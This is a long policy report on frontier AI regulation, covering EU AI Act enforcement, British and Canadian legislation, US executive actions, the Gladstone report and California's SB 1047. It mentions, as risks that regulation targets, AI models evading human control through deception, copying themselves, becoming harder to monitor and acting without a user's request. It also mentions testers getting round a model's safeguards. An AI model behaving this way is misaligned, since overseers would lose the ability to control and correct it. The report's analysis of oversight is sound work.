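Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral among the signatories. Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but the Act still binds Meta, which must show that it complies in another way.

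Other parts of the Act slipped. In June 2026 the Parliament and the member governments approved a package of amendments, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which changed the timetable:

| Rules | Original start | Start under the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | August 2025 | No change |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | No change |
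| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or of children | None | December 2026 |

France, Germany and Italy had wanted Europe to regulate uses instead of models. By August 2026 the Commission could enforce the rules on models, while most of the rules on high-risk uses would not take effect for more than a year.

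The AI Office first used its new powers within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the Office's first formal requests for information to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Some requests went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can conduct its own evaluation of a model.

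The evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). It can also draw on 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, which also mentions a new channel for whistleblowers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigns for strict enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". The Commission also had to consider Trump, who had accused the EU of "robbing" American companies when it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law.

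By late November the Commission was still gathering information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where the EU was affected, and what they had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. An open letter from three campaign groups, joined by Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to ensure full enforcement, under which the Commission's questions could lead to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The letter also complained that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, including how much compute they used, which a regulator must be able to check to be sure which models those duties cover.

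### Britain's missing bill

Britain began by testing AI models and postponed legislation. Its AI Safety Institute, which Sunak had announced just before the Bletchley summit, hired researchers from leading labs and examined the models that companies chose to share. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the big developers had still not given the institute access to their models before release.

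The Labour government elected in July 2024 seemed ready to make cooperation compulsory. In the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, it said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech* mentions talk of a draft bill by the end of 2024. Twenty months after the speech, there was still no bill or consultation on one.

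The original, modest plan would have required companies to submit their large language models to the institute for testing, according to Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*, a Romanian news report. Ministers delayed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration, because they did not want to discourage investment. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, then proposed a broader law for the next session that would also cover copyright. This combined a fairly popular idea with a bitter dispute in which Elton John and Paul McCartney opposed the government. In a survey cited in the same report, 88 percent of Britons thought the government should be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a serious risk.

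Relying on goodwill left the institute without guaranteed access to models. The institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, mostly tests American models, and the Trump administration at one point blocked testers outside the United States from seeing them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that testing had resumed by October 2026. A British law could have required companies to give access as a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it might not have helped much if the US government had forbidden them to comply.

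Ministers kept saying they might legislate. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in August 2026 that regulation could follow if voluntary testing stopped protecting the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. In October he promised to look at better reporting of AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

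In November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in British rules in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), including no legal right to examine models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt a release. The committee also called for controls on training and on the internal use of unreleased models, which is where the European law is weakest.

The only bill aimed directly at frontier AI came from Alex Sobel, a Labour backbencher, who introduced a proposal to ban superintelligence in September 2026. Miotti's group Control AI had drafted it. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of superintelligence, an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities. That test would be hard to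 apply to a model before it exists, so the bill would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors". Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave the bill little chance of passing because it lacked government support and backbenchers' bills rarely become law.

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, told senior MPs that AI had reached a "tipping point". He quoted a letter from the institute, which believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces part of the letter. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists a new cabinet committee, a review of government cyber defences and £500 million for purposes that include testing frontier models. Burnham did not announce a frontier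 AI bill, though more than two years had passed since the King's Speech.

### Canada's bill runs out of time

Canada introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, before ChatGPT's release, as part of a larger bill on privacy. It would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems, but it left the government to define most of these later. The strongest penalties, including prison, were for people who released a system knowing it was likely to cause serious harm. In late 2023 the government proposed amendments to add duties for general-purpose systems, but did not propose a compute threshold or a licence.

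Critics complained that ministers had consulted too few people and that the official in charge of enforcement would report to the same minister who promoted the industry. A parliamentary committee was still working through the bill on 6 January 2025, when Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and suspended Parliament, causing all unfinished bills to lapse. The bill failed because it had moved slowly and an unrelated crisis intervened, not because opponents of AI regulation defeated it in a vote.

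Mark Carney's government did not bring it back. Its bills of June 2026 deal with social media, chatbots and privacy. CityNews' *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* (2026) explains that chatbot companies would have to reduce harmful content and have a plan for users at risk of suicide or violence. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, promised a regulator "with teeth", according to BetaKit's *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*. Protecting users is a sensible aim for regulation, but the bills would not require developers to test whether a model can help make a weapon or escape its controls.

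### What the allies agreed in 2024

The allies found it easier to cooperate on testing than to pass similar laws. On 1 April 2024 the United States and Britain signed a memorandum under which their safety institutes would develop shared tests, exchange staff and carry out at least one joint exercise. Later that year the institutes tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, though neither institute had the power to delay either model. The American testers got around Claude's built-in safeguards in most of their attempts.

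Three days after the memorandum, American and European officials met in Leuven, Belgium, for the Trade and Technology Council, a forum for aligning their rules. They set up a dialogue between the EU's AI Office and the American institute and added to their list of shared definitions. This made test results easier to compare, but the European law and the American executive order remained as different as before.

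The promise that came closest to a pause was voluntary. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, agreed to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable. If they could not keep a model's risks below those levels, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The word "develop" extends the promise to training as well as release, so it goes further than most of the European Act. But each company would choose its own levels and judge whether it had reached them, and nobody could punish it for being wrong. The companies were supposed to publish their policies by the next summit, and several, including Mistral, missed the deadline.

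In September the United States, Britain and the EU signed the first binding international treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, had drafted it. The treaty requires governments to ensure that AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They can apply its rules directly to private companies or deal with those companies in some other way, and they do not have to apply it to national security. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each government must consider whether to impose a moratorium or ban on particular uses of AI that it thinks are incompatible with human rights, but these provisions would not stop a company from training a larger model.

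### The split in Paris

The next summit took place in Paris in February 2025, three weeks after Trump returned to office. France renamed it the AI Action Summit and gave more attention to investment, jobs and energy than to catastrophic risk. JD Vance, the American vice-president, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and criticised European rules for burdening American companies.

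Around 60 countries, including Canada, India and China, signed a declaration in favour of "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain did not. The British government said the text was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Some campaigners suspected that it simply wanted to please Trump, which it denied.

The declaration set no limits on frontier models, so the missing signatures did not prevent any. Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity because it paid too little attention to the risks. Vance's speech probably had more effect than the declaration, because he told allies that strict rules for American companies could damage their relations with Washington. On the same day, the Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI, though member governments had been struggling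 to agree on it for some time.

By the end of 2026 all three governments were again seeking an international agreement. The EU was raising AI rules at the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and Canada had proposed an international Technology Stability Board. Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, wants G20 members to sign a "Manchester Compact" at a summit that November. Burnham's suggested principles are that people should be able to control AI, that developers should be open about risks and report incidents, that independent experts should check their work, and that bad actors should be kept from getting the technology. The AI Act already requires some of this, including incident reports, but developers can comply with a reporting rule far more easily than they can prove that people will stay in control.

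The compact would not have much effect on frontier models unless the United States signed it. The Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts Burnham's position with that of Trump, who had written in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

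## The US executive branch in 2024, reporting and testing without a licence

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. In 2024, it required American developers of the largest AI models to tell the government what they were training, how they protected it and what their safety tests found. Developers did not need permission to train or release these models.

### What companies had to report

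*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) covers "dual-use foundation models", which are general-purpose models that have at least tens of billions of parameters and could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Examples include models that make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, that automatically find and exploit software flaws, or that evade human control through deception. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards against these dangers.

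To settle who had to report, the order set numerical thresholds, which the Commerce Department could later replace:

| What the duty covered | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Most models | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| Computing clusters | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second, in one data centre with very fast internal connections |

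A cluster would need about 100,000 Nvidia H100s to reach the third threshold. At full speed, it could finish a run of 10^26 operations in less than 12 days. But 20,000 H100s at 40 percent of full speed could finish the same run in under five months, so a company could reach the training threshold with a cluster too small to require reporting.

The order also did not specify which number format to use for the cluster threshold. In September 2024 Musk announced that xAI had switched on 100,000 H100s in Memphis. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which put the cluster's maximum just under the threshold of 10^20. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which put the cluster well over it.

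A developer of a covered model had to report:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected that work against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how they were keeping them secure
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and what the company had done about them.

Until the government published testing guidelines, the third item included any tests a company had run on whether its model could help with biological weapons, find software vulnerabilities, influence events or copy itself. The order did not require companies to run these tests, so on a plain reading, a company that had not checked whether its model could copy itself had nothing to report about that.

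Biden based these duties on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president make sure American industry can supply the national defence. It allows the government to demand reports and inspect a company's records and premises. Someone who wilfully refuses can face a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The threat of prison would presumably deter a frontier developer's executives more than the fine, which is tiny for a company of that size.

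The reporting powers did not let officials stop a training run. If a company's report had alarmed them, they could have asked the company to pause, warned Congress or looked for authority under another law. The order was therefore much weaker than a licensing requirement, though knowing about a dangerous project would have given officials more options.

In the order, Biden also told the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. He used a different law for this part, telling Congress in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75* that he was relying on emergency economic powers. The department proposed the rules in January 2024 but did not finish them while he was president.

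The order also left room for stronger limits. It instructed the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways of overseeing the "training, deployment, publication, or use" of models that might help people make weapons of mass destruction. That phrase covers nearly everything a developer does with a model, but acting on a recommendation would still have required legal authority.

### The reporting rule

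On 26 January 2024, the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to companies it believed were developing such models. In September it proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024). Anyone planning a training run above 10^26 operations within six months would have to notify the department, as would anyone acquiring a large enough cluster. This would include universities and private individuals, though few of them could afford such a run or cluster.

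Companies would have to file notices every quarter. A company reporting on 15 April, for example, would list its plans up to 15 October. Officials would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. If it had no further plans, it would still have to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters. The department promised to keep the answers confidential. This would protect trade secrets but prevent outside researchers from checking the companies' claims.

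The proposal raised the connection speed that defined a cluster from the order's 100 gigabits a second to 300, and dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre. It added a fourth subject for questions, "other information" about safety, reliability or national security risks, which gave officials a lot of freedom over what to ask. It left biological models to a separate survey. It defined training to include fine-tuning, which Heim and Koessler would leave out of the compute count. It did not make clear whether a developer should add together the compute used in each stage.

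The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, a surprisingly wide range eight months after a mandatory survey. It expected the new respondents to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the paperwork. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks' work for one employee. Even ten times that would be a small cost for a company that spends tens of millions of dollars on a single training run.

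In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, submitted for the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to the use of compute thresholds. At worst, though, a harmless model above the threshold meant eight weeks of work for one person.

The legal reasoning was more vulnerable. Because the Defense Production Act covers military supply and infrastructure protection, the department had to justify safety reports on those grounds. It argued that manufacturers would put AI into aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable and secure. It also wanted to know whether to "stimulate development" of more of them. These arguments are reasonable, but they are an indirect basis for asking whether a chatbot can copy itself to another server.

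The rule was still a draft in mid-November, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Trump revoked the order before the department finished the rule, and had officials review everything the government had done under the revoked order, as his replacement order in the Federal Register (2025) shows.

### Testing by agreement

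Under the order, companies reported the results of their own tests to officials. To run separate tests, the government relied on the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced during the Bletchley summit. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and does not regulate companies. It had a small budget and could not require companies to give it access to their models.

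On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies would give it access to major new models before and after release, and work with it on measuring and reducing risks. The institute planned to share its findings with the companies and with its British counterpart. The two institutes' joint tests of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet that autumn were an early result.

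Voluntary testing lets willing engineers explain how a model works and give testers versions without the usual safeguards, and it can start without two years in court. But a company can withdraw just when testing would be most useful.

Biden gave the institute more duties in a national security memorandum on 24 October 2024, which his staff had prepared under the executive order. The memorandum made the institute the government's main contact for companies that wanted their models tested. The institute had 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release, covering dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The National Security Agency and the Department of Energy would handle classified tests, including those for nuclear weapons risks.

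Most of the memorandum was about using AI faster. It directed the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI, and other departments to attract foreign experts, speed up data centre construction and protect American developers from spies. A companion document restricted some government uses and required a human to stay involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither document limited what companies could train. The administration wanted both to beat China in AI and to check that developers were working safely, but only the checks on companies were optional.

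### Whether to restrict open-weight models

The order directed the Commerce Department to consider whether to restrict open-weight models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on internet policy, collected 332 public comments. It published its conclusions on 30 July 2024, a week after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which was too small to trigger the order's reporting duty.

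According to NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can retrain the model for a new purpose, such as answering questions in a neglected language or removing the safeguards. This usually takes much less money and skill than building a model. The developer can no longer see what people do with the model or take it back. Mistral released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that lets users pass copies directly to each other.

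Supporters of open release pointed to its benefits. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' records to OpenAI. Academics can study a model's inner workings, and a start-up can build on it without depending on a competitor. Users can also get around the safeguards on closed models, sometimes with instructions they find online. Databricks, a software company that had released its own open-weight model, argued that the government should allow such releases "even at the frontier level". Meta, Microsoft and several civil liberties groups wanted the government to consider how much open release added to existing dangers.

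NTIA agreed to use this test, which it calls marginal risk. Under its *Background* chapter, a danger counts only if it is greater for open-weight models than for closed ones, greater than the danger from other technologies such as search engines, and greater than the danger from open-weight models that people can already download. The same conditions apply to benefits.

An invented example shows how the test works. Suppose that 1,000 people want to make a dangerous virus:

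| Help available | People who succeed |
|---|---|
| Internet searches only | 10 |
| A closed model | 12 |
| An existing open-weight model | 14 |
| A new open-weight model | 15 |

The new model leads to five more successes than internet searches, three more than a closed model, and only one more than the open-weight model that people already have. Banning the new model could therefore prevent at most one success, and might do more harm than good.

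The test prevents lawmakers from blaming a model for information available in any library. Its weakness is that the comparison starts over with each release, so ten new models could each add one success and look almost harmless, although together they would double the number in the first row. NTIA partly anticipated this, writing that the existence of one unsafe open model does not make it wise to release another, but it did not propose a limit on the total.

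In a later chapter, *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, NTIA compared restricting open-weight models, monitoring them and simply promoting them. It chose monitoring because it thought the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good. It recommended that the government not restrict such models "at this time", but collect evidence, judge it against thresholds set in advance, and be ready to act.

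That was a fair reading of the evidence in 2024, but NTIA acknowledged a difficulty with the plan. Researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, so they may not prove that an open-weight model is dangerous until thousands of people have copies.

NTIA's best answer was to measure the delay between the first closed model with a given ability and the first open-weight model to match it. If testers found that a closed model could help build a biological weapon, and open-weight models were a year behind, the government would have a year to respond. When DeepSeek released R1, the delay on some tests of reasoning was about four months. The Commerce Department's reporting rule, which would only have required companies to report information, was still unfinished four months after the department published the draft. A government that relied on monitoring would have needed a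 restriction ready in advance and the legal power to impose it.

Foreign access was another concern, and an American ban could only partly address it. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama for military use. Restricting later American models might have slowed such work, but it would also have encouraged developers everywhere to build on Chinese open-weight models, over which Washington had no influence.

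### The Gladstone report

A far stricter plan came from Gladstone AI, a four-person company that had briefed officials about AI since 2021. In February 2024 the company delivered *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), a study for which the State Department paid $250,000. The study warned that advanced AI could help people build weapons of mass destruction or escape its developers' control. It drew on conversations with more than 200 people in government, AI companies and other organisations. Many news stories accurately described the study as a government-commissioned warning of extinction, but its first page states that it does not represent the views of the State Department or the US government.

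The plan has five "lines of effort":

1. Interim safeguards over one to three years, including a government observatory to follow AI progress, basic safety rules for developers and tighter control of the chip supply.
2. Training for officials, a warning system and contingency plans for AI emergencies.
3. Public money for safety research, and technical standards.
4. A new regulator, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, with the power to license development and release, as well as civil and criminal liability for harm.
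5. International law, an agency to check compliance and joint controls on the supply of chips.

The executive branch could start the first line of effort itself, but creating the regulator would require an act of Congress. TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* describes two thresholds for training models. Companies would need permission to train a model above the lower threshold, and training above the higher one would be illegal until there was enough evidence of safety to raise it. The regulator could also lower the higher threshold if existing models turned out to be dangerous.

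The plan also covered research. It urged the government to consider making it a crime to publish the weights of powerful models, possibly with prison sentences. It also suggested that the regulator explore blocking the publication of methods that make training more efficient, because they could eventually let people train dangerous models on small computers. Gladstone conceded that this might harm American companies and be unworkable.

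The plan bases its thresholds on "breakout time", a term borrowed from nuclear policy. Here it means the time someone would need to train a model from scratch that matches the best existing one. In Gladstone's example, the government wants at least 18 months before anyone could secretly build an equivalent of GPT-4, even under pessimistic assumptions.

A rough calculation shows what this implies. Eighteen months is about 4.7 × 10^7 seconds, and a common estimate of GPT-4's training compute is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP:

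(2.1 × 10^25) ÷ (4.7 × 10^7) ≈ 4.5 × 10^17 operations a second

About 450 H100s at full speed could do this. To be sure of 18 months' warning, the government would have to know about every cluster of that size, which is less than half a percent of the size at which Biden's order required a report. If better methods made training four times as efficient, the number would fall to about 110 chips. A long warning time therefore requires low thresholds that keep falling as training becomes more efficient.

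Mowshowitz (2024), in *On the Gladstone Report*, liked the structure of the plan but thought its example thresholds were far too low. He is a writer who takes the danger of extinction very seriously, so his objection was not that of someone who wanted no rules. His alternatives appear in the last column:

| Rule | Gladstone's example starts at | Mowshowitz would start at |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter duties | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
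| Licence | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP |
| Ban on training | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP |

GPT-4, which millions of people were already using, exceeded the example's threshold for a ban. A model subject only to the lighter duties would also move into the licensing tier if it scored 70 percent on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. This test would have become outdated within months, because in June 2024 Google released Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model that took about 4 × 10^23 FLOP to train and scored 71 percent.

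Edouard Harris, the report's lead author, answered that all of these numbers were illustrations and that the regulator would choose the real ones. He said the examples showed how to calculate a consistent set of thresholds, and that any fixed figure would soon be out of date. His brother Jeremie told VentureBeat (*Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*) that the report deliberately left details open for the same reason. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but expected people to treat the examples as proposals anyway. Mowshowitz's expectation seems right, because readers cannot judge a ban without some idea of what it would cover.

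Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that without an outside shock, the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt the ban on training. The government's policy was to require more openness above a threshold rather than to forbid anything. Allen also wondered whether a ban on open-weight models would move their developers to Europe. In TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024), the computer scientist David Bader found "a lot of hype" in the report but also real threats.

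Mowshowitz had a better complaint about the evidence. Some of the most alarming passages quoted a few anonymous employees of AI companies, and Gladstone did not say how many of its 200 contacts agreed with them. The report also left out what he considered the best arguments against regulation, namely that governments often write bad rules and that large companies learn to use them to their advantage. A reader of his essay added that a legal limit on compute would give researchers a strong reason to do more with less of it, which would make the limit a worse measure of danger.

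### How far a president could go alone

Biden's order left open whether a more determined president could have imposed a licence or a ban without Congress. The Institute for Law and AI, a think tank that studies the legal questions AI raises, examined the available powers in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* (2024). The main candidates are all laws that Congress passed for other purposes:

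| Existing power | What it could do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, information | Require reports and inspections | Does not include approving or refusing a training run |
| Defense Production Act, priorities | Put government orders first, and direct scarce goods | Exists to supply national defence |
| Emergency economic powers | Block dealings in which foreigners have an interest | Needs a foreign threat, and exempts "informational materials" |
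| Export controls | Require a licence to send technology abroad | Generally do not cover published information |
| Funding and contracts | Attach safety conditions to federal money | A company can refuse the money |
| Consumer protection | Punish unfair or deceptive business practices | Mostly works after the harm |

A president who wants to do more than collect reports would be most tempted by the priorities power. Trump used it in 2020 to make General Motors produce ventilators. A president might try to use it to move computing power from a dangerous training run to safety testing. But Congress designed the power to get things made, and a court could well reject its use to block a training run.

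Conditions on federal funding seem more likely to survive a legal challenge, but private investors pay for most frontier training. The government could still refuse to buy AI from companies that skipped safety tests. This might persuade a developer that wants military contracts to run the tests, but it would not affect one that sells only to consumers.

The Supreme Court had also made it harder for agencies to use old laws for new purposes. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use a little-used provision to change how the country generates electricity. An agency needs clear permission from Congress for a decision of such economic and political importance. Licensing a technology as economically important as AI under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about military supplies, would invite the same objection. Requiring companies to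 file reports is a much smaller step, and the Act explicitly mentions reports.

In June 2024 the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, which ended a 40-year-old rule that judges should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges must now decide for themselves what the law means. If a company had sued over the reporting rule, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a court that its broad reading of "national defense" was the best one, not just a reasonable one.

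A national emergency would not necessarily give the president the power to halt AI training. During the Korean War, Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike from interrupting the supply of weapons. In 1952, two years after Congress passed the Defense Production Act, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so without Congress. A president who halted AI training on his own authority would face that precedent, though judges might be more sympathetic if the danger were obvious and there were no time to pass a law.

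The First Amendment's protection of free speech is a different kind of obstacle because it also binds Congress. How much it matters depends on what the government restricts. Running 20,000 chips for five months is mostly conduct, like operating a factory, so a limit on training is probably the easiest to defend. A limit based on the amount of computing would apply regardless of the model's output, which would weaken a developer's argument that it needs to train a model to express something.

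At the other extreme, the government can rarely block a scientific paper or any other publication in advance, even to protect national security. In 1979 it persuaded a judge to block a magazine article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, relying on a law that specifically restricted nuclear secrets, but it dropped the case after other publications printed similar material. If it had tried to block papers on efficient training, as Gladstone suggested, it would have had no such law to rely on and no weapon as familiar as the hydrogen bomb to point to.

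No court had decided how to treat model weights, which fall somewhere between chips and papers. The closest precedents concern computer code. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged a rule that required a licence to publish his encryption program. A federal appeals panel held in 1999 that the rule violated his freedom of speech. The court withdrew that decision so it could rehear the case, but the government loosened the rule before the rehearing. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

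Weights are weaker candidates for protection because people don't read them to learn the publisher's views. In 2001 a third court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed. The government could defend a ban on open-weight models in the same way, but it would need to show that the danger was real and that the ban did not restrict much more speech than necessary. In 2024 it would have had to explain NTIA's recent finding that the evidence was insufficient.

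Even reporting duties can be vulnerable under the First Amendment. In September 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated it by making social media companies report how they handled subjects such as hate speech and disinformation. Biden's order would probably have survived a similar challenge, because it required companies to report less controversial facts, such as the location of a computing cluster or the result of a test, and did not make them publish those facts.

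Congress could have settled the question of presidential authority by passing a licensing law, but no law could have given Congress the power to censor research papers.

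## California's SB 1047, the frontier safety bill vetoed in 2024

A state legislature can create duties that a president acting alone cannot. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in California. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

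### Which models the bill covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar thresholds, apart from adjustments for inflation.

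Two real models show how the test works. Suppose that an Nvidia H100 chip runs at 40 percent of its full speed, or about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, and rents for $2 an hour. Then

cost ≈ $2 × training compute ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600)

| Model | Training compute | Estimated cost | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | $53 million | No |
| Grok-3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP | $640 million | Yes |

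The bill would not cover Llama at any rental price, because Llama used too little compute. The figure for Grok-3's compute is an outside estimate, but it is so far above the threshold that even a large error would not bring it below.

The cost test matters more for models close to the compute threshold. At these prices, a run of exactly 10^26 operations costs about $139 million. If chips became 1.4 times more cost-effective each year, the rate in the *Science* paper, the same run would cost less than $100 million after about a year, and the bill would no longer cover it. On Heim and Koessler's lower estimate of $70 million, the bill would not have covered it from the start.

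Wiener aimed the bill at the next generation of models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June 2024 analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, put the most advanced models of the time at roughly a tenth of the bill's compute threshold.

### What counted as a critical harm

The bill dealt only with disasters, which it called critical harms:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
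- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried them out or gave precise instructions
- mass casualties or the same amount of damage from a model acting with little human oversight, if a person who did the same would be committing a serious enough crime
- other harms of comparable severity.

The bill did not define "mass casualties". It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which resembles NTIA's marginal risk test. Because the standard was an ordinary person, the exclusion would not cover a model that pieced together how to make a weapon from obscure virology papers, even if an expert could have done the same.

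### What developers would have had to do

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, including by sophisticated attackers, and be able to shut down the training and every copy under its control. It would also have had to write a safety and security protocol that explained how it would test for critical harms, how it had considered later modifications to the model, and when it would order a shutdown. The developer would have had to publish a redacted version, and the state's attorney general could have asked for the full one.

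The bill would have required developers to assess, before releasing a model, whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm. They would also have had to add safeguards and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. From 2026, developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted report. A senior executive would have signed a yearly statement of compliance.

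The bill would have required developers to report a safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours. Incidents included the theft or escape of model weights, and a model acting on its own without a user's request, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. An incident could qualify before anyone was hurt, so the rule would have covered some near misses that the European AI Act seems to leave out.

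The bill would have barred companies from punishing employees who took their concerns to the attorney general or the state's labour commissioner. This protection extended to contractors and unpaid safety advisers, and to warnings about models too small for the rest of the bill to cover. Companies would also have had to offer an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns.

The bill would also have required operators of very large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, keep records for seven years, and be able to shut down a customer's training run.

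A developer whose violation hurt someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety could face a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For Grok-3, on the estimate above, the maximum penalties would be $64 million and then $192 million. The attorney general could also sue for damages.

### When the state could have stopped a model

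Under SB 1047, a developer would not have needed permission to begin training a model once it had a safety protocol, security measures and an off switch. If it started without them, the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction even if nobody had been harmed, because the bill's limit on penalties did not apply to injunctions.

An injunction would not have been easy to get. Nathan Calvin notes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors, so he had no reason to understate its power. The attorney general would also have had to learn of the training run in time to stop it. A minor omission from the safety protocol would probably not have been enough to halt a run.

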